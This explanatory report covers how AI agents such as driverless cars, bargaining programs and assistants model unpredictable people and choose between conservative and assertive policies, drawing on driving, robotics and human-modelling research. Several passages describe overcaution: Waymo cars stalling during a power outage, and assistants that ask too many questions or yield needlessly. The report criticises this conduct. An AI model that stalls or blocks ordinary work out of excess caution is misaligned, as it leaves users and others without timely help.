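# How AI agents should model and respond to unpredictable people

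## What makes a person unpredictable, and what conservative and assertive mean

Driverless cars, negotiating programs and coding assistants choose their actions partly by predicting what people will do, and some people do not behave as predicted. Robotics, economics and research on AI assistants share the problem of how an AI system should model a person, recognise when the model has failed and act in the meantime. This problem has become practical now that driverless taxis run on city streets and assistants act on their users' files.

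An automated car is on a highway on-ramp that is about to end. Traffic in the next lane is dense, and the only usable gap is in front of a driver who may open it or close it. The car has to guess whether that driver has noticed the car and is willing to slow down. It also has to guess how the driver will react to its next move, which is harder. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that inching forward can help, because the driver's reaction shows whether they will yield.

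Drivers refuse to yield to merging cars often enough that a self-driving car has to plan for it. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) extracted merges from about 95 minutes of video of a congested Chinese on-ramp. They called a merge "rude" if a car that began behind the merging vehicle pushed past it, and "courteous" otherwise. They counted 789 courteous merges and 288 rude ones, so a little over a quarter of the merging drivers lost the gap they first went for. The classification is based only on the cars' positions, so some of the "rude" drivers may not have seen the merging car.

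The automated car in this example is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that takes actions over several steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, as working "with little to no human oversight". That definition fits a driverless taxi better than an assistant that stops to ask its user a question. The wider definition is more useful here because the choice between asking and acting matters a good deal in this report.

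A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023) tested policies for a car merging onto a main road. Under one of them, a car in the merging zone joins the main road if the vehicle behind is more than 2.5 seconds back and would take more than 5.6 seconds to hit it at present speeds. Otherwise, the car gives way.

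A *human model* is the agent's representation of what a person wants, knows and is likely to do next. Even the one-sentence rule contains a crude human model, because the 5.6-second test assumes that the driver behind keeps a steady speed. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared two richer models on a simulated merge. One was a neural network that predicted a driver's motion from past driving, without modeling the reasons for it. The other assumed that the driver had aims, such as making progress and avoiding other cars, and estimated how much each aim mattered to the driver. Many systems use a looser version of this second model, called the noisily rational model, in which better actions are more likely but any action is possible.

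### Five reasons for a departure from the norm

A *departure from the norm* is behaviour to which the agent's human model assigned a low probability, so unpredictability depends on the model as much as on the person. An agent that expects every driver to yield would see a departure in a quarter of the merges that Wang and colleagues recorded, and an agent with a better model would see far fewer. The same happens with assistants. In the house-building game of *AssistanceZero* (2025), human models that assumed near-optimal play predicted people's actions poorly and built houses faster than people did, although there was nothing odd about the players.

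Expectations also depend on the setting. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025), a formal vocabulary for machines that interpret human behaviour, ties each expectation to the person's role and notes that breaking speed rules means something different in controlled airspace than on a highway.

When a person departs from the model, the agent needs some idea of why to decide how to respond. The table distinguishes five reasons and gives an invented example of each.

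| Reason | Driving | Bargaining | Using an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | A driver reading a text closes the gap without seeing the merging car | A buyer types 1,500 instead of 15,000 | A user names the wrong folder for deletion |
| Unusual aims | A driver lets nobody in, so as not to lose the friend's car ahead | A seller takes a lower offer from a buyer who will keep the shop open | A user wants slow, plain code because pupils will read it |
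| Different knowledge or beliefs | A driver brakes for an ambulance that the automated car has not detected | A buyer turns down a fair price because a cousin has offered a better one | A user removes a safety check, believing that another program performs it |
| Deliberate exploitation | A driver cuts in, counting on the automated car to brake | A buyer invents a rival offer because the program matches any offer | A user claims a manager's approval because the assistant never verifies it |
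| Change over time | A driver who was opening a gap speeds up and closes it | A seller in no hurry on Monday needs the cash by Friday | A user who wanted a rough draft decides halfway through to publish it |

A slip is not evidence of what the person wants, and a horn or a quick "did you mean 15,000?" may be enough to correct it. Ellis and colleagues take their account of error from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished slips (a right intention badly carried out), lapses (something forgotten), mistakes (a faulty plan or judgement) and violations (deliberate breaches). A worker who skips a step on purpose to save time is committing a violation, and has an aim that the model left out.

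Unusual aims and unusual beliefs look much alike from outside, because in both cases the person is acting sensibly given what they want and believe. New information affects the two cases differently. The user in the table will probably change the request if told that no other program performs the check, but telling the teacher that the code is slow will change nothing. Sometimes the person is right and the agent is missing a fact, as with the ambulance, and an agent that treats the odd behaviour as an error then ignores a warning. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a human model that allows for much of this. In it, people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect deliberation, and their beliefs about what others will do may be wrong.

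Unlike the other reasons, exploitation depends on the agent's own policy. Giving way to a distracted driver ends the danger, but if the driver expected the agent to give way, doing so confirms that expectation. Arbabi and colleagues suggest that some drivers may turn combative if automated cars gain a reputation for always putting safety first, and there is some evidence that drivers treat automated cars differently. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, in which aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to act aggressively towards automated cars than towards human-driven ones. The same drivers also felt more anxious and less comfortable around the automated cars, so unease could explain the result just as well as opportunism.

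Whatever else makes a person unpredictable, their behaviour can also change over time, so the evidence the agent has already gathered becomes less reliable. Arbabi and colleagues simulated a neighbouring driver who behaved normally for three seconds and then accelerated to close the gap. The automated car, which had begun speeding up to merge in front, had to abandon that plan, brake hard near the end of the ramp and let the other car past.

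Telling the reasons apart is hard even with far better evidence than a car has. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) studied people thinking aloud as they learned unfamiliar games, and sorted their errors into false beliefs about the game, failed plans and slips of execution. This sorting drew on the game's source code, the record of every move and the players' commentary. A merging car has only a few seconds of another vehicle's motion, so it will often have to act before it can determine why the person did something odd, and its policy has to cover those cases.

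### Conservative and assertive policies

An agent with a *conservative policy* yields, concedes or asks when it is unsure of the person. An agent with an *assertive policy* proceeds, holds out or acts on its best guess unless the person stops it.

On the road, a conservative car yields and an assertive one goes. Arbabi and colleagues call two of their car's options "give-way" and "merge-in". In bargaining, a conservative program lowers its price when it cannot tell whether the buyer is about to leave, while an assertive one repeats its price and waits. When an instruction is vague, a conservative assistant asks the user to clarify, while an assertive one does the work based on the most likely reading and leaves the user to object.

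Conservative and assertive are matters of degree. Lowering the two time limits in the one-sentence merging rule makes it assertive. Arbabi and colleagues found that with low limits, a driver on the main road braked hard in almost half of the simulated merges. With higher limits, the car gave way more and caused less braking. They set both limits at the median of recorded human merges for the version they tested against other planners.

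Conservative behavior disadvantages different people in each of the three fields. A car that yields delays its passenger and the traffic behind it. A negotiating program that concedes gives its owner's money to the person it was unsure about. With an assistant, the user is usually both the unpredictable person and the one who is delayed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request.

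### Why conservative does not simply mean safe

Caution does improve safety in some settings. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested pairs of language-model drivers on a simplified merging task that pairs of people had already done, using only their cars' motion to settle who went first. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, left an average of 9.28 metres between the cars and never crashed. People left 3.85 metres and crashed in 2.83% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, left almost the same gap as people, 3.84 metres, but crashed in 25% of trials. People also took account of relative speed, which neither model did in the same way, and this may be part of why they could keep a short gap more safely than Gemini.

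That task had two cars and nobody waiting behind them. It also offers little evidence about agents that are cautious because they model people poorly. Mustafa and colleagues ran five planners through 20 simulated on-ramp merges each. The most cautious one predicted the other cars' paths without allowing for its own influence on them. It took 11.5 seconds on average to merge, compared with 8.3 for the planner that probed its neighbours, and it still collided in 10% of runs, while the probing planner never did. Three planners that overestimated their chances of being let in collided in 15–25% of runs. The ranking is uncertain because each planner had only 20 runs, so 10% is two crashes. But waiting longer did not make up for predicting badly. At the extreme, a cautious planner finds no acceptable move and stalls.

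A stalled car is a hazard and a nuisance to everyone else. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The cars also sometimes request confirmation before they proceed, a check the company set up out of "an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. During the power cut the requests piled up, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage itself, and it describes blocked streets, not injuries. It responded by giving the cars more information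 about outages so that they could cross more decisively.

Waymo had already been making its cars more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a product director, Chris Ludwick, on the aim of making the cars "confidently assertive", and reports his view that cars that are too passive become disruptive. Ludwick also said the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, so safety was not the only motive. Not everyone welcomed the change. One pedestrian told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front.

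Invented cases show the same problem in the other two fields. Suppose a program is selling a van for an owner who would accept as little as 8,000 dollars (the *reservation price*), to a buyer who would pay 9,500. If the program cuts its price each time the buyer goes quiet, it can end at 8,000, which is 1,500 dollars less than the buyer would have paid. A buyer who spots the pattern will go quiet on purpose next time. An assistant that asks forty questions before it books a trip wastes the time it was supposed to save. By the thirtieth, the user may be agreeing without reading (*approval fatigue*), so the questions no longer protect them from mistakes.

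### How rare odd situations are

An agent needs none of this for most driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built an open dataset of unusual situations for testing end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into a path. From a sample of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automated mining kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers approved about 30% of what the mining had found, leaving about 0.03% of the sample, or roughly one mile in three thousand.

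The categories include debris, animals and flooded roads as well as cyclists who lose control and pedestrians who make unsafe moves specific to the automated vehicle, so the figure is not a rate of unpredictable people. An everyday refusal to open a gap would probably not qualify. For the situations that did qualify, raters scored possible paths out of ten. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or hesitation, so overcaution counted as an error even in these situations.

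The small share adds up across a fleet. In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles. At the rate in that sample, about 30,000 of those miles would involve odd situations, and a learned model of human behavior is likely to have the least data on them. Arbabi and colleagues trained their model on recordings without collisions and found that it predicted badly when a collision was close. A move could look reasonable under the model's predictions but prove catastrophic in the simulator, so they added a penalty to keep the car out of such situations. Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since a model that failed on every odd mile could still be right on 99.97% of the distance.

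## Choosing a model of the person

The driver beside the merging car can let it in or close the gap. Suppose this driver would rather avoid a squeeze at the end of the ramp, so letting the car in is worth 2 to them and closing the gap is worth 1, in arbitrary units. The agent's estimate of its chance of getting in depends on how it assumes people act on such values. The table lists seven kinds of human model, ordered from most to least assumed about the driver.

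| Human model | What it needs | What it predicts well | Departures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational person | The value of every action to the person | Easy choices, and exploitation if the values allow for the agent's reaction | Slips, unusual aims, beliefs the agent does not share, change over time |
| Noisily rational person | The same values and one number, β | How often people pick the better of two simple options | Unusual aims and beliefs, which look like noise; change over time |
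| Risk-sensitive person | Payoffs, their probabilities and several more numbers | Choices between a safe option and a gamble | Unusual aims, facts only the person knows, change over time |
| Person who plans with limited effort | Values, and a guess at how people search for a good action | Mistakes on hard problems by people who manage easy ones | Unusual aims, false beliefs about the facts, exploitation |
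| Set of user types | A list of types and how common each one is | Differences between people, including exploitation if the list has an exploiter | Anyone not on the list, and people who switch type |
| Model learned from recordings | Many recordings of similar people in similar situations | Common behaviour, whatever the reason for it | Rare slips, and exploitation or change that began after the recording |
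| Set of physically possible actions | Limits such as maximum braking and acceleration | Nothing about what is likely | None |

### Rational people, with and without noise

An agent that models the other driver as perfectly rational expects the driver to take the better option, which is to let it in, every time. This works when one option is much better than the other. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues) found that people took the better option in 93% of trials when the payoffs were far apart. But some drivers do close the gap, and the model gives that a probability of zero.

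The noisily rational model leaves room for them:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The agent calculates the exponential for each option and divides it by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. In the merge, the chance of getting in is e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + e^β), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). That is 95% at β = 3, 62% at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 0, where the driver chooses at random. As β grows, the model approaches a perfectly rational driver. A β of about 1 gives 73%, which happens to match the share of courteous merges that Wang and colleagues counted on the Chinese on-ramp.

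The model never puts the better option below 50%, however low β goes. A driver who is following a friend's car may value closing the gap at 5. An agent that still believes the value is 1 can only lower β, and even at β = 0 it predicts a 50% chance of refusal from a driver who will refuse every time.

### Risk and limited planning

Kwon and colleagues tested a case where people tend to err in the same direction. They asked 30 people recruited online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. In one version the light turned red 95% of the time, and in the other 5%. Most people said they would stop in both, although accelerating had the better average payoff in the 5% version.

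Kwon and colleagues modelled this with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk from behavioural economics. It changes the values before they go into the exponential formula. Each extra unit of gain or loss counts for less as the total grows, and the model weights losses separately from gains. It also overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

The same model can describe a reckless driver. Suppose closing the gap is worth 3 without a crash and −197 with one, and the chance of a crash is 1%. The average is still 1, so at β = 3 the noisily rational driver lets the car in 95% of the time. A driver who counts losses at half their size values closing the gap at 1.985 and lets the car in 51% of the time.

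In a second task, people and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Three-quarters of the people in the laboratory built the stable tower. A noisily rational model cannot predict that, because it gives the stable tower a probability below 50% at any β above zero. If people feel gains as their square roots, the stable tower is worth about 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0, so choosing the stable tower makes sense. The ten people in the laboratory finished sooner when the robot used the prospect-theory model, because the robot no longer reached for the cups they wanted.

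A model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit the data better, so the closer fit in these two tasks is weak evidence by itself. In a third, more convincing test, the researchers fitted both models to 17 people's routes through one maze and used them to predict the same people's routes through another. The prospect-theory model still did better overall. However, this model requires the agent to know the payoffs and probabilities, which a merging car would have to guess.

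People also choose badly because working out the best action takes effort. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue one when the path to the orange is hard to find. If another maze has an equally long path to the orange star that is easy to find, the noisily rational model predicts the same choice in both mazes, because it looks only at the value of each action. The paper's model assumes that the person runs a search and stops early, and it uses the person's moves to estimate both what they want and how many steps they searched.

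The new model predicted 44% of simulated maze-walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisily rational model, but those walkers planned exactly as the new model assumed. Its advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. In a game where players describe colours to each other, it was slightly ahead in one comparison and behind in the other. The estimated search lengths were still informative, because they were longer for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move. An agent that knows a person has stopped searching early can offer a hint, when it might otherwise conclude that the person wanted something else.

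### A set of user types

Two different populations could produce drivers who let others merge 73% of the time. In one, every driver is noisily rational with β = 1. In the other, 73% of drivers always let people in and 27% never do. Before the agent has seen a particular driver act, its prediction is the same for both populations. After that driver has closed the gap once, the chance that they let the agent in next time is still 73% in the first population but zero in the second.

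An agent can allow for this by assigning a probability to each of several types of person and updating the probabilities as it watches. One type can be a driver who exploits automated cars by counting on them to brake. The agent's designer has to think of the types in advance or find them by grouping people by their recorded behavior, as Jacob and colleagues did with chess players. If a driver fits none of the types, the agent will settle on the closest one, possibly with great confidence.

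### Models learned from recordings

The other approach is to record people and train a network to copy what they do next. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether such a model helps an agent cooperate. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it.

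At the time, agents had reached expert level in Go and StarCraft by playing against copies of themselves. An agent trained this way in effect models a person as another copy of itself. This does little harm in a two-player contest, where a person's unexpected mistake only helps the agent, but it hurts both partners in a shared task. In the paper's toy example, an agent that relies on its partner to play well expects a reward of 8 and gets 1.

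Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained one agent with this imitation as its partner and others with AI partners trained without human data. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The agents trained without human data had developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

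The imitation was crude and sometimes walked into its partner over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random when stuck. It also never learned, whereas the real players learned the agents' habits and adapted to them, which probably narrowed the performance gap between the agents. Even so, training with this imitation prepared an agent better for people than training with a copy of itself.

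Since the 2019 agents, researchers have widened the range of partners that agents practise with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners had all aimed for the highest score. When a person wanted to cook only tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. The proposed remedy is to include practice partners with odd preferences, even preferences that lower the score.

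*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent, CoMeDi, to handle many ways of sharing the work. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, though the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045). The agent in *CooT* (2025) instead learns its partner's habits during play. In its human study, each person played with seven agents in each of three kitchens, so the agents can be compared on the same person, which the 2019 design did not allow.

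More varied practice does not help much with behaviour that hardly appears in any recording. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in driving data from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted each vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation around it. Standard driving models assume that actual accelerations follow a bell curve around the prediction. On average, that assumption underestimated how often accelerations fell more than five standard deviations from the prediction by a factor of about 71,000.

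Chen and colleagues propose a curve whose tail shrinks much more slowly than a bell curve's. The probability of a deviation larger than σ is (1 + σ/a)^(1/k), where a sets the scale and k, a negative number, sets how fast the tail falls. At one German highway site they fitted a = 2.21 and k = −0.223, which puts about one acceleration in 200 beyond five standard deviations, compared with about one in 1.7 million under a bell curve. Near misses are far rarer than one in 200, so most of these accelerations must be harmless surprises. The evidence linking the curve to danger comes from the researchers' traffic simulations, where it produced crash rates in line with real statistics.

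The noisily rational model has a similar weakness. It uses one number, β, to account for both everyday rudeness and rare disasters, and no single value fits both. If the merge has a third option, swerving into the merging car, with a value of −10, the probability of that option at β = 3 is less than one in a quadrillion. Lowering β to 0.5 raises it to about one in 650, but also reduces the chance of getting in to about 62%.

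An agent can avoid the problem by considering every physically possible action without assigning probabilities. Suppose the other car is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and can accelerate at 3. In two seconds it could stop after about 6 metres or travel 26. An agent that plans for every point in between is protected against slips, odd aims and exploitation, provided the limits on braking and acceleration are right. But in dense traffic a 20-metre range covers the gap and much of the road around it, so the agent may never enter it.

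### Odd preferences or poor reasoning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot show an AI agent what a person wants or how rationally they pursue it, even if the agent has watched for so long that it can predict the person perfectly. For example, a driver who closes the gap when another car tries to merge may want to keep their place in the queue and be acting sensibly on that wish. The driver may instead want to let the car in, but be so bad at it that every action has the opposite effect. Or the driver may want nothing in particular and close gaps out of reflex.

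Their proof splits a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). This behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the values and always produces the behaviour observed.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd explanations, because they can be very simple too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Describing a planner that ignores the reward function takes barely more code than describing the behaviour itself. Describing a person who wants something and pursues it takes about as much code as describing one who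 wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it.

One argument is that a realistic explanation of a person's behavior has to be longer than an unrealistic one, because it must record how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, and the argument about simplicity also depends on using a reasonable programming language.

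The result matters less for a merging car than for an agent meant to help someone or predict how they would react to something new. All the explanations predict the same behaviour in situations already observed, and the car only has to predict whether the gap will close. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a person who cares little about the distant future and a person who cares little about the goal will avoid the same effort. If both skip their physiotherapy exercises, a reminder of the long-term benefit might persuade the first person but probably not the second.

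People judge each other's mistakes all the time, so they must be using assumptions that do not come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a few on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out a person who always does the worst thing, so they also assumed either that the person is roughly good at getting what they want, or that the agent knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

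Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that did the learning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not model planning. It trains a network on examples of behaviour labelled with the person's goal, so that the network learns to infer goals directly from behaviour. The network came close to the highest possible score on a test from Shah and colleagues. The method requires those labels, and it works only if the people it is later used on behave like the people in the examples.

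An agent can also get more information by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns which ones work, while the agent sees only the picks. Suppose the user recognizes 80% of successes but also mistakes 10% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time will then seem to work 45% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 45% of the time, so the agent can't tell them apart just by watching.

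An agent can test a user for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict existing beliefs, by making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of failures is enough if the user starts out confident in the option. The test can fail for a fixed bias like the 80% one, and it requires deliberately spoiling the user's results, which few assistants could justify.

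A person who is still learning is harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) replaces the assumption that people act well with the weaker assumption that they improve over time. In one version, the person gradually becomes noisily rational. The paper proves that some methods can then recover what the person wants, but that in other cases no method can guarantee this.

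### When a less accurate model plans better

An agent may do better without a more realistic model of the person, even when researchers know one. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an app that nudges people towards a distant goal, such as finishing a course of physiotherapy. The app has to predict when someone will give up and settle for a nearby distraction, which depends on how they value future rewards.

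Psychologists find that people discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where a larger k means a more impatient person. Most planning software uses exponential discounting, where the reward keeps γ^t of its value, because it makes the calculations much easier. Moore and colleagues set γ to 1/(1 + k). At k = 1, both formulas halve the value of a reward one step away, but a reward three steps away keeps a quarter of its value under the hyperbolic formula and only an eighth under the exponential one.

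All the simulated people discounted future rewards hyperbolically, and the hyperbolic model better predicted how they valued their options. The app still earned more reward with the exponential model. The hyperbolic model's errors more often led the app to stay silent when someone was about to give up. The exponential model overestimates people's impatience, so its errors lead to extra nudges. In this simulation, a needless nudge reduced the app's reward by 0.1, while a person giving up reduced it by 1 and removed the chance to earn 1.

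This advantage appeared only while the app was still learning how people's actions led to the goal or away from it. When the researchers gave the app that information, the hyperbolic model did as well as an app that knew everything about the person. The exponential model also needs a good estimate of k. No real people took part in the study, and the result could change if mistakes had different consequences, for instance if users deleted the app after a few needless nudges.

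A simple model of a person can be good enough for one way of choosing actions and harmful in another. Carroll and colleagues built an imitation of a person that worked well as a practice partner. But a planning program that used it to work out its moves in advance got stuck in loops when paired with a slightly different imitation.

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) treats two human models as equivalent if the agent's best policy is the same under both, even if the models disagree about what the person will do. If the merging car should go whenever its chance of getting in is above 60%, it will go at both β = 0.5 and β = 3, and a better estimate of β would not change what it does. If the threshold is 80% instead, the two values lead to opposite actions, so the estimate is worth some effort.

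## Noticing when a person departs from the model

Suppose the merging agent considers three hypotheses about the driver. It assigns a probability of 85% to a reliable driver, who has the values used so far (2 for letting the car in, 1 for closing the gap) and β = 3. It assigns 10% to an erratic driver, who has the same values but β = 0.5, and 5% to a driver who prefers to close the gap, who has the two values swapped and β = 3.

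The driver then closes the gap, and the agent updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of this action under that hypothesis, then divides each result by their total, 0.126, so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of closing the gap | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable driver | 85% | 4.7% | 0.040 | 32% |
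| Erratic driver | 10% | 37.8% | 0.038 | 30% |
| Driver who prefers to close the gap | 5% | 95.3% | 0.048 | 38% |

The agent forecasts the driver's next move by averaging the three hypotheses' predictions, weighted by its belief in each. It estimates an 87% chance of being let in before the driver closes the gap, about 51% afterwards, and about 21% if the driver closes a second gap.

An agent without the third hypothesis reaches a very different estimate using the same arithmetic. If it starts with 90% on the reliable driver and 10% on the erratic one, it moves to 53% and 47% after the closed gap, and still estimates an 80% chance of being let in next time. After a second closed gap, it estimates 66%. However many gaps this driver closes, the estimate can never fall below 62%, the chance that an erratic driver would let it in. Both agents update correctly, so the choice of hypotheses matters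 as much as the updating.

Sometimes every hypothesis predicts badly. Suppose the driver swerves into the merging car. Only the erratic-driver hypothesis gave this any real chance, and even then it was about one in 650. The agent becomes almost certain that the driver is erratic, so its forecast widens, but only because its list included a hypothesis vague enough to allow for nearly anything. Dividing by the total hides how poorly the whole list predicted the swerve. That total was about one in 6,500, and an agent that keeps track of it can tell that it may be missing a hypothesis.

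### Confidence in the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this kind of updating to fly a small drone around a walking person. They treated a low β as a sign that the robot's model fits the person badly, whereas researchers usually take it to mean that the person is irrational. For example, someone who steps around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but would look irrational under a model that predicts a straight line because the drone cannot detect the spill.

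The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities whenever the person moves. As the low values become more likely, the forecast covers more of the room and the drone keeps further away. It rejects any path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. The method can also track β together with which of several destinations the person is heading for, or which type of driver they are, such as distracted, cautious or aggressive. The robot can use a drop in confidence as a signal to re-estimate the rest of its model.

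Between observations, the drone also moves its belief slightly back towards an even split, so that older evidence counts for less. Suppose the driver in the merge has already let in five other cars. An agent that gives old evidence full weight is 99% sure that the driver is reliable, and after the driver closes one gap, it still estimates a 92% chance of being let in next time. If the agent moves its belief a tenth of the way back to an even split between observations, the estimate falls to 57%. The lower estimate is better if the driver has run out of patience, but worse if the driver was briefly distracted.

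To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared a drone that updated β with drones that kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three did about equally well. When people avoided a spill, the drone that updated β kept a greater distance from them than the other two and arrived sooner. When people walked to a destination that was not on the drone's list, the updating drone was no safer than the others but arrived several seconds sooner. The people in the recordings could not react to the drone. The method also assumes that people do not react to it, which makes it a poor fit for a merge.

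Later systems relax that assumption. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) gives the robot two hypotheses, that the person is concerned about danger or that they are not, and updates them after each action. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) sets the width of the forecast without β. The robot simulates people's responses to its current plan, measures its prediction errors and uses them to set a safety margin. It then replans with that margin and repeats the process. The margin's reliability depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

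The early systems were slow because they calculated a probability for every place the person might reach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead follows 8,192 sampled futures in parallel on a graphics processor, producing about 125 forecasts a second for one person. The robot tracks β and the person's destination together. The paper reports tests on a real robot that shared a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people.

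An agent can also learn in advance where its model of people tends to fail. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate traffic rules into a logic program that scores each possible path by how well it obeys the rules. A small neural network, trained on past scenes, then determines whether the scores influence an existing predictor. It learns to exclude the scores where people are unlikely to follow the rules. On recordings of 24,984 road users, the method changed most prediction errors by less than 1% and none by much more than 2%, and it made a few slightly worse. Because the network learns from past scenes, it would probably miss a new kind of rule-breaking.

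### Predictors built for rare behaviour

An agent would have fewer departures to notice if its predictor handled rare behaviour well. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAML, a predictor that scores how unusual a vehicle's motion is. What it measures includes sudden changes in speed, the curvature of the path and how close the vehicle is to hitting a neighbour. SAML also stores typical patterns of motion. When the current motion resembles none of them, it gives more weight to rare categories.

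The researchers compared predictors on the 1% of cases that each one predicted worst in nuScenes, a collection of city driving recordings. Each predictor produced five paths, and only the closest counted. SAML's closest path ended 14.72 metres from where the vehicle went, an error 20.3% smaller than the next-best predictor's. Removing the step that favours rare categories raised SAML's error by 30.5%. Even with that step, its error was about three car lengths, compared with an average of 2.34 metres over all cases.

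In one of SAML's failures, a car reversed on a two-way road, but SAML predicted it would drive forward. In another, a car stood at an angle, as if about to back into a parking space. SAML predicted it would reverse, but it edged forward. Rao and colleagues conclude that the model can detect a rare situation without being able to infer what the driver intends. SAML uses its score to choose a forecast, but a planner could also use the score as a reason to distrust that forecast.

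Reported gains on rare cases depend heavily on how researchers choose the cases. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reported a final error 28.8% lower than the next-best model's on the hardest 1% of nuScenes. When the researchers judged each model on its own worst 1%, against a different set of rivals, SAIL's lead was 8.4%. Its error on that test was 17.21 metres, larger than the error SAML had reported a few months earlier.

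### Partners and opponents

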